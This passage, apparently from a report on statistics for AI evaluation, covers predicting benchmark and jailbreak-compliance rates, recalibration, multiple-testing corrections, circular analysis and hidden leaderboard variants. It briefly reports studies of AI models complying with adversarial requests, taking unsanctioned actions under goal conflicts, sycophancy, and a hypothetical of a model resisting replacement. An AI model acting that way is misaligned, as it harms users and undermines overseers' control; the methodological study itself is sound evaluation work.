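The equation can reduce the cost of testing a new combination of known parts. A full run on SWE-bench Verified costs roughly $350 to $500. Ge and colleagues predicted the abilities of 30 held-out combinations, then updated each estimate as results came in, choosing tasks that the agent had close to a 50% chance of solving. Before any testing, the average error was 0.79 on the log-odds scale, about the difference between a 50% and a 69% chance of success. Testing on random tasks without this starting estimate took about 10 tasks to reach the same accuracy. By about 40 tasks, the methods were equally accurate.

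### Predicting results on unseen benchmarks and questions

Some researchers try to predict a benchmark score before the benchmark exists. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, gave AI models written descriptions of benchmarks, with names and results removed, and asked them to predict the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-5's predictions for results published in 2025 were off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 points for always predicting the average score. In a small comparison, seven doctoral students were off by 19.6 points on questions where predicting the average score was off by 21.7.

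Predictions with an error of 15 points are too inaccurate to replace testing, but their order was more useful. When two parts of the same benchmark differed in difficulty, GPT-5 picked the harder one much more often than chance, especially when the gap was large. A designer could therefore use such predictions to decide which tasks to build first. GPT-5 did as well on results published after its training data ended as on earlier ones, which suggests that it wasn't simply recalling scores. However, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were already widely studied, and much less would be known about a newly released AI model.

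The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition, one of 16 that NeurIPS (2026) accepted for its competition track, sets a harder problem. Entrants submit code that estimates the probability that an AI system answers a question correctly, without running the system. As Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* explains, the code receives two sets of inputs:

- **The AI system:** name, developer, release date, date of testing, scaffold and its version, reasoning effort, and other recorded settings.
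- **The question:** full text, other attributes, and any tools or agents involved.

The training data are public and include none of the test questions. Entrants may add their own data. An entry can request some known outcomes before it makes its predictions, up to a limit that ranges from 0 to 31. A limit of zero tests whether features alone are enough, while larger limits test how quickly a method can adapt.

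The competition computes a weighted Brier score separately for each AI system. An entry could do well on a system that nearly always passes by using only the system's pass rate. The known outcomes help estimate that rate, but even with 31 of them, the estimate of a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

Each submission is scored on a newly drawn sample of up to 1,000 recorded responses. If the squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean squared errors of two equally good submissions would typically differ by nearly 0.01 by chance. The submission period ended in November 2026, and Stanford AIMS planned to begin its analysis on 1 December, so no results had been published in the first days of that month.

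### Predicting how new AI models respond to harmful requests

Having a few known outcomes, as in the competition, is also common in safety testing, where an evaluator can run a few probes of a new AI model but not a full test. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) studied how well a few probes predict the share of 2,622 adversarial requests that an AI model will comply with. They had results for 79 AI models and repeatedly split them at random into 50 for training and 29 for testing.

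They compared three basic estimates:

- **Simple sampling** uses the share of the probes that the AI model complied with.
- **A Rasch model** also accounts for how often other AI models complied with the same probes.
- **A similarity method** turns the AI model's responses into embeddings and predicts its compliance rate from those of AI models that respond in similar ways.

With five probes, a weighted combination of all three was off by 10.8 percentage points on average, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model alone. Combining similarity with simple sampling improved on simple sampling alone by 5.2 points with five probes, 2.4 with ten and 0.3 with 50. The best weight for simple sampling rose from 17% with one probe to 84% with 50, much as partial pooling relies more on an AI model's own rate as its runs accumulate.

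The study's main claim is that its methods can identify the most compliant quarter of AI models with about 98% fewer probes. That figure is for 50 probes, where the methods' area under the precision–recall curve (a summary of precision across all levels of recall) was 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for a random ranking. But simple sampling does almost as well with 50 probes, so most of the reduction comes from sampling and little from comparison with other AI models. That comparison helps most when an evaluator can run at most ten probes.

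Harmless probes worked about as well for the similarity method as a typical category of harmful probes. This suggests that the method detects a general style of responding, and that evaluators could do some early screening without harmful material.

Helm and colleagues divided the AI models randomly between training and test data, which limits what their study can show about future releases. The 82 AI models originally collected came from 24 providers, so many of the test models had relatives from the same provider in the training data. Helm and colleagues do not report testing predictions for new developers by holding out one provider at a time, or for later generations by holding out the newest AI models.

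The compliance rate of Gemma 3 4B, a small AI model, ranged from 22% to 80% across 100 different system prompts. An estimate for an AI model without a system prompt may therefore be badly wrong once a company adds one, so the new setup needs its own probes.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which predicts misalignment from training data, held out AI models and datasets together. Its main test used the five strongest AI models and nine datasets, and AUROC was about 0.80. Across 200 random splits, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, so a single random split could have made the method look mediocre or excellent. The results varied mainly because the effect of a dataset depended on the AI model.

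### Why new generations break old relationships

Evaluators often most need predictions for the strongest new AI models, which are also the hardest to predict from older results. Bowyer and colleagues tested this with methods that estimate a full benchmark score from a few questions. They fitted the methods to the weakest 50% or 70% of AI models on a leaderboard, then tested them on the strongest 30%. The average score on a random sample of questions was a better estimate than those from every method except AIPW, even the regression that had worked best on familiar AI models. AIPW, which is closely related to prediction-powered inference, uses predictions only to adjust the result from a random sample, so it loses little accuracy when the predictions are poor.

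A later release date alone may harm predictions less than a large jump in ability does. *DISCO* (2025) describes another method of estimating scores from a few questions and compares it with testing on a random subset.

| How the AI models were divided | Advantage over a random subset |
|---|---|
| At random | 6.5 points |
| By date | 7.1 points |
| By performance, with no gap between the groups | 8.7 points |
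| By performance, with a gap between the groups | 1.8 points |

The paper argues that such a gap doesn't occur in practice, because early versions of new AI models are often weaker than the best existing ones. This is reasonable for most models, but less reassuring for an evaluator testing the first release that clearly surpasses all earlier ones, when a wrong prediction could matter most.

The loss occurs partly because old tasks become too easy. A run provides information about ability in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. This is 0.25 at a 50% chance but about 0.02 at 98%, so an evaluator needs roughly 13 times as many runs at 98% to estimate ability equally well. The few remaining failures may also come mostly from faulty tasks, in which case features that once predicted difficulty will no longer predict failures.

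The meaning of a feature can also change. A developer's name stays the same when the developer adopts a new method of safety training, and "high" reasoning effort may involve far more computation in a new AI model than in an old one. The training data don't show such changes. Disagreement between predictors can be a partial sign of them, and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses it to help estimate how reliable a predicted benchmark score is. However, predictors fitted to the same old data can agree on a wrong prediction.

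The data often change over time. Stanford AIMS gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with results for 72 AI models and 1,055 problems. About 11% of the possible results are missing because older AI models attempted only the first 713 or 880 problems. Raw pass rates make the newest problems look easier than they are, since only newer and generally stronger AI models have tried them. IRT can adjust for this if one ability determines success on both old and new problems. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) points out that many methods for estimating scores from a few questions can't use such data well, because they need every earlier AI model to have answered the same questions.

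To find out how quickly predictions go out of date, an analyst can fit a statistical model to results from AI models released before a cut-off date, test it on those released in the next six months, then move the date forward and repeat. Every feature has to use only information available at the cut-off. If a task's estimated difficulty includes results from later AI models, information from the future leaks into the test.

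### When to recalibrate and when to refit

When predictions start to fail, the analyst has to decide whether a small correction is enough. Suppose a new AI model's log-odds of success are 2 higher than predicted on every task. The old statistical model might predict a 27% success rate on tasks where the true rate is 73%. Its ranking of tasks is still correct, so the analyst only needs to add 2 to the log-odds of every prediction.

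That correction takes few new results. For tasks with success rates near 50%, 20 independent runs on different tasks estimate the shift with a standard error of about 0.45, and 100 runs reduce it to 0.2. With fewer runs, it is better to combine the new results with a starting estimate, as Ge and colleagues and Helm and colleagues do.

Correcting the average prediction doesn't help when a feature's effect has changed. In the invented data, removing the oversight notice doubles the odds of failure. Suppose the notice has no effect on a new AI model, which fails 20% of the time with or without it. After the analyst corrects the average, the old equation will still predict failure rates of about 26% without the notice and 14% with it. The overall rate is right, but the predictions would mislead anyone relying on the notice as a safeguard. Detecting the change is also much harder than correcting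 the average. An evaluator would need about 180 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of finding it.

A sensible approach is to compare the average prediction with the observed pass rate first, then check the ranking and the main setup effects within the new AI model. If only the average is wrong, a new intercept is enough. If the ranking is still good but the predictions are too extreme, the calibration slope needs correcting too. If the ranking is much worse or an important effect has changed, the analyst should refit the equation with the new data. People should check at least some of the new outcomes, in case the judge makes different errors on the new AI model.

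The analyst can refit without discarding the old results by letting each effect differ between generations of AI models and partially pooling the estimates. Partial pooling keeps the new estimate close to the old one until there is enough evidence to move it. This works best for setup features. For a model feature such as developer or release date, a new AI model adds only one case, so the analyst should usually wait for several more releases before changing those coefficients.

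## Multiple testing and selective reporting

Evaluators who recheck several features on every new AI model soon accumulate many significance tests, and some of those tests will be positive by chance. A test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist. If an analyst independently tests 20 features that have nothing to do with failure, the chance of at least one false finding is

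1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

If an analyst tests 20 features that are unrelated to pass or fail results, using a 5% significance threshold, one will look significant on average. If the analyst reports only that one, readers can't distinguish it from a feature that the analyst chose in advance and tested once. Correlation between the features doesn't change the average, but false findings then tend to occur together, so the chance of at least one is lower than it would be with independent features.

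Adding AI models increases the number of comparisons faster than adding features does. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* points out that evaluators' standard tools compare two AI models, while *K* models form *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs. Thirty AI models form 435 pairs, and if all 30 were equally good, about 22 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. Arawjo gives the example of eight AI models with five prompts each, which make 40 combinations and 780 comparisons.

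### Error rates and corrections

A family is a set of tests corrected together. The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false finding in the family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of findings that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no findings.

Suppose five tests give *p*-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.30. Without a correction, four are significant at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and compares every *p*-value with the result, 0.01. Holm's method compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. Both methods keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate instead. It compares the *i*-th smallest *p*-value with *i* × 0.05/5, finds the largest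 *p*-value at or below its threshold, and counts that one and all the smaller ones as significant.

| *p*-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010, pass | 0.010, pass | 0.010, pass |
| 0.012 | 0.010, fail | 0.0125, pass | 0.020, pass |
| 0.020 | 0.010, fail | 0.0167, fail | 0.030, pass |
| 0.035 | 0.010, fail | not reached | 0.040, pass |
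| 0.30 | 0.010, fail | not reached | 0.050, fail |
| **Findings** | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Holm's method never finds fewer effects than Bonferroni and gives the same protection, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for *p*-values. The choice between Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg depends on the consequences of a mistake. Holm suits a claim that a safeguard works, because one false finding could lead a company to rely on it. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually better for screening setups that might raise the failure rate, because a missed effect could lead to an incident, whereas a false alarm only requires a retest.

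Software often reports adjusted *p*-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. Holm's adjustment multiplies the smallest *p*-value by 5, the next by 4 and so on, then raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match. The five values above become 0.020, 0.048, 0.060, 0.070 and 0.30. If the fourth *p*-value had been 0.025, its adjusted value would have risen from 0.050 to 0.060 to match the third. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library, compared nine AI models on MMLU and found three gaps that had the same adjusted *p*-value, 0.065, for this reason. Adjusted values show which findings remain significant after correction, but they don't precisely measure the strength of each comparison.

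Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% guarantees only that the share of findings that are false will average no more than 5% over many repetitions of a study. If none of the effects is real, Benjamini–Hochberg will report no findings in about 95% of repetitions, but in the other 5% every finding will be false. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of AI models' preferences, overstates this guarantee by saying that no more than about 5% of the findings declared are expected to be false.

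### Which tests belong in one family

No formula determines which tests belong in the family, and recent studies have made very different choices. *evalci* corrects across all 36 pairs of its nine AI models, although it highlights only the eight pairs that are neighbours in the ranking. This is sensible because any of the 36 could have become a neighbouring pair. After the correction, three of the eight highlighted gaps were not significant. *Incoherent Values?* corrects separately within each AI model. That is reasonable for claims about one AI model, but if 20 AI models had no real effects, we would still expect about one of them to show a significant effect.

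Encarnación and colleagues audited chat and programming access, with and without web search, and divided their tests into two groups. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the primary tests, which covered disagreement between answers, consistency, word overlap, citation rates and the main effects on accuracy. They labelled the rest exploratory, including separate analyses of the two benchmarks, and reported uncorrected *p*-values for them. This is a good compromise if researchers choose the primary tests before seeing the results, but they have to label exploratory findings as such wherever they report them. The paper's introduction highlights a statistically significant accuracy gap between chat and programming access on SafetyBench, which is exploratory by the paper's own rule because it comes from a single benchmark.

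Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the broadest family in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, treating all 166 tests in the paper as one family. They trained small AI models to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to adopt a user's stated opinion. After Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 77 results remained significant. A reasonable guess is that about four of these are false positives, though the method doesn't identify which. The correction is valid for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence. Mytsyk and colleagues consider such dependence plausible because their tests share questions and starting models.

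Adding tests to a family can make Benjamini–Hochberg less strict, because many strong effects raise the *p*-value limit for the doubtful ones. With 77 findings among 166 tests, the limit was 77/166 × 0.05 = 0.023, while Bonferroni would have required a *p*-value below 0.0003. An analyst could make a weak result pass by adding tests of obvious effects, which is another reason to fix the family in advance.

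A result can also survive correction without being meaningful. One of the 77 findings is a 24-percentage-point fall in sycophancy in an AI model that had collapsed into giving the same answer to everything. It never changed its answer under pressure, but its accuracy under pressure fell by 25 points. Mytsyk and colleagues flag this case. They tested only for improvements, so a change for the worse can never count as significant. They also trained each configuration only once, so the *p*-values don't include variation between training runs.

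Losing significance after a correction is not evidence that an effect is absent. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models anticipate users' needs, calculated 36 correlations between benchmark scores across 16 AI models. Of the six correlations between its "recovery" score and existing benchmarks, three were significant under Benjamini–Hochberg and none under Holm. *ProactBench* takes the Holm result as support for its view that recovery measures something new. But with 16 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant even without a correction, so recovery could still overlap substantially with the existing benchmarks.

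### Error and power in simulations

Arawjo tested 11 ways of handling multiple comparisons in the simulations behind evalstats, a software package for small evaluations. Each simulation compared 3 to 20 AI models or prompts on the same questions. Power is the chance that the truly best model or prompt differs significantly from every other. The table gives averages for yes-or-no outcomes.

| Method | At least one false finding when all are equal | Power |
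|---|---|---|
| Friedman–Nemenyi | 0.0% | 7.8% |
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% |

The methods differ little, except for Friedman–Nemenyi, an older test based on ranks. Even Benjamini–Hochberg identifies the best option only about a quarter of the time, so an evaluator would usually gain more from adding questions than from using a better correction. Its low error rate in the table can mislead, because Benjamini–Hochberg limits the chance of a false finding to 5% only when all the AI models are equal. In that case every finding is false, so the false discovery rate and the family-wise error rate are the same.

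Shaffer's method improves on Holm's by ruling out impossible combinations of equal pairs. If AI models A and B differ, C can't be equal to both, so at most one of the two remaining pairs can be equal. After the first significant difference among three AI models, Shaffer's p-value threshold is 0.05, compared with 0.025 for Holm's. Romano–Wolf resamples the data to estimate how strongly the comparisons are correlated, which allows a less strict threshold when AI models tend to fail the same questions.

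Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more questions and Shaffer for fewer. On real benchmark data with 10 questions, Romano–Wolf had a family-wise error rate of 7.8%. Arawjo also prefers Shaffer if any group has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome. Most safety tests with rare failures meet that condition, as do the 24 AI models that never fail in the invented data.

Correcting the *p*-values doesn't widen the confidence intervals, so they remain too narrow for a reader who scans them for the largest difference. Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction when all the intervals should be correct at once. With 20 comparisons, it widens each interval by raising its confidence level from 95% to about 99.7%.

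### Shrinkage as an alternative

*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) argues that a hierarchical statistical model can make corrections for multiple testing unnecessary. Such a model partially pools the estimates, moving them toward each other, whereas corrections only widen the intervals around them. The pooling is strongest when the true effects vary little, which is when false findings are the greatest concern.

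Suppose an analyst estimates the effects of 20 prompt wordings, each with a standard error of 0.3 on the log-odds scale, and the largest estimate is 0.70. Taken alone, that estimate has a 95% interval from 0.11 to 1.29. If the 20 estimates vary only slightly more than expected by chance, the analyst might conclude that the true effects have a standard deviation of only 0.1 around zero. Partial pooling then shrinks the largest estimate to 0.07, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.26. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.6, the estimate shrinks only to 0.56 and its interval still excludes zero.

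The argument is strong for a large set of similar effects but weaker for three or four, because with so few effects, the prior largely determines how much they shrink. Shrinkage also doesn't guarantee a particular family-wise error rate, and it can't account for tests that the analyst ran but left out of the statistical model. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) describes the issue of multiple Bayesian comparisons as still unclear, but notes a proposal that a hierarchical structure solves it.

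A Bayesian regression doesn't provide this protection automatically. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi et al.) uses a fixed normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 for each feature coefficient. In the example above, that prior would shrink the estimate of 0.70 only to 0.64, whether or not the other 19 estimates looked like noise.

### Counting features with "at least one" effect

One chart in *Propensity Inference* shows how the number of comparisons can distort a simple count. Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a separate regression to each of 253 pairings of an AI model with an environment. For each setup feature, the chart shows the number of pairings with at least one significant difference between two of the feature's values. A feature with two values allows one comparison, but a feature with eight allows 8 × 7/2 = 28, so it has more chances to be counted. Three of the 12 features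 have eight values: the scenario's date, the label for the reasoning section and the claims about who can read the reasoning.

The 28 comparisons are not independent, because each value appears in seven of them. If they were independent and each had a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95^28, or 76%. The table's figures account for the overlap, under the assumptions that the feature has no effect and that the data measure every value equally well.

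| Values of the feature | Comparisons | Chance of at least one false finding | Expected count in 253 fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% | 13 |
| 5 | 10 | 29% | 72 |
| 8 | 28 | 51% | 129 |

An irrelevant feature with eight values could therefore appear to matter in ten times as many pairings as one with two. The actual counts of false findings would be lower, since 74 of the 253 pairings had no unsanctioned behaviour and could almost never show a significant effect. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that features with more values have an advantage in this chart and say they did not try to correct for it.

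The problem doesn't undermine their findings on goals and goal conflicts, which have two values each. Those effects went in the expected direction 92% of the time, whereas chance effects would do so about half the time. An analyst could compare features fairly by running one overall test for each feature in each pairing to check whether results differ between any of its values. Every feature would then have the same 5% chance of a false finding.

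### Circular analysis

Selection can also happen before the main data collection. When Järviniemi and colleagues first built their environments, they typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour, so they changed the environments until some appeared, which sometimes took around a dozen modifications. They warn that such tuning can lead to circular analysis.

If an evaluator revises a scenario until an AI model misbehaves, misbehaviour will probably fall in the next set of runs, even if the evaluator's next change has no effect. This is regression to the mean, the tendency for an extreme result that partly reflects luck to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 versions of a scenario that threatens to replace the AI model, and runs each version 40 times. If the true failure rate is 5% for every version, the version with the most failures will have an observed rate of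 about 12% on average. The evaluator then removes the threat from that version and runs it again. If the threat has no effect, the expected rate is 5%, and the evaluator could wrongly conclude from the drop that the AI model had been trying to preserve itself.

Rerunning the chosen version with the threat still in place would remove this element of luck, but not the whole problem. The evaluator kept the wording that worked best with the threat, so almost any change might reduce misbehaviour. A useful check is to change something irrelevant, such as the company's name, and see whether misbehaviour falls about as much as it does when the threat is removed.

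As their main safeguard, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each modification on random combinations of setup features and on randomly chosen AI models. They aimed for changes that raised the average rate of unsanctioned behaviour across combinations, so the tuning did not depend on any single feature, such as a threat, being present.

The safeguard was incomplete because the random draws favoured goal conflicts and some other values. For example, 89% of draws included a stated goal, so the researchers mostly saw how their changes worked when a goal was present. As they note, this could make the rarer conditions look less prone to unsanctioned behaviour than they are, which would exaggerate the effects of goals and goal conflicts. The bias is probably not large, because the draws were similarly uneven (85% to 15%) for whether the unsanctioned action would work, and that feature had little effect.

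### The winner's curse and hidden variants

The winner's curse is the tendency of the best result in a group to overstate the winner's true quality, because the result is partly due to luck. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants of an AI model and each score has a standard error of 1 point. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 2 points too high on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, because the variants tend to get the same questions right, the excess is about 0.6 points.

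Corrections for multiple testing don't remove the exaggeration in statistically significant estimates and can increase it. When the true effect is one standard error, significant estimates in the right direction average 2.5 times the true value without a correction and 3.4 times after a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, because the stricter threshold excludes smaller estimates.

The number 27 comes from Singh and colleagues, who documented that Meta tested that many variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison platform before one release. Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tried or how similar they were. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead stops being statistically significant. The answer depends on the lowest correlation between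 any two of the variants' scores.

They applied the method to 394 claims that an AI model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the next-ranked model from another provider. Only three of these leads were statistically significant, even without correcting for hidden variants. The typical lead was 0.17 standard errors, while a one-sided test requires 1.64 for significance. On a crowded leaderboard, sampling error is therefore a much bigger problem than hidden selection.

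Hidden selection could make some of the few clear leads statistically insignificant. The top-ranked AI model led by 2.61 standard errors. If every pair of hidden variants had a correlation of at least 0.56, this lead would remain significant with up to 17 variants. That limit falls to eight when Yang and Chen also allow for selection in the other estimates in the calculation. With 27 variants, the lead would remain significant only if the correlation were at least 0.85. The third-ranked AI model's lead of 1.81 standard errors would lose significance with three variants. On a later version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors remained significant after every adjustment for 27 variants.

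The correlation is hard to guess, even from similar variants. In one family of fine-tuned AI models, it was 0.90 across individual answers but 0.46 for the overall score. The score weighted two benchmarks equally, and the smaller one, with 1,319 questions, contributed 91% of the sampling variance. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of single questions, the correlation for the score rose to 0.92.

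A lead that fails this test may still be real, and failing doesn't show that the developer tested hidden variants. Passing shows only that at least one of the developer's variants is better than the competitor, and that variant may not be the one submitted. The method assumes the developer fixed the set of variants in advance, so it doesn't cover a developer who keeps creating new ones in response to benchmark scores.

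### Preregistration and fresh data

Preregistration limits selective reporting by letting readers see which choices were made in advance. Before collecting data, researchers publish a dated plan that states the event and its cut-off, the judge, the features, the equation, the family of tests and when they will stop collecting runs. Without a plan, even one question can produce many tests. An analyst with three possible cut-offs, two judges and a choice of whether to exclude refusals can test the effect of the oversight notice in 12 ways. If the notice has no effect and the tests are positively correlated, the chance that at least one test is significant is between 5% and 46%.

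Researchers can have good reasons to depart from a plan, but they should disclose the changes. Järviniemi and colleagues list three departures from their preregistration. They dropped three AI models that proved too expensive, changed the baseline for measuring how much the features explain, and ran one regression instead of the planned two. They report that the two statistical changes made very little difference. Readers can judge such changes for themselves only if they can see the original plan.

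Exploratory findings are still useful as candidates for a new test. An analyst who screens 20 features and finds two promising ones can test just those two on fresh data, correcting for two tests instead of 20. The data must be new in the way the claim requires. To confirm a model feature, the analyst needs new AI models, not more runs of the same 30. If the environment was tuned, only runs outside it can rule out circular analysis. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators either ask developers how many variants they tried and how they decided which to try, or score the chosen variant on independent data.

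The confirmation study should also be large enough to allow for the winner's curse. If the true failure rates matched those in the invented data, 6.7% without the notice and 3.3% with it, about 670 independent runs in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true difference were half as large, with rates of 5.0% and 3.3%, the evaluator would need about 2,250 runs in each condition for the same chance.
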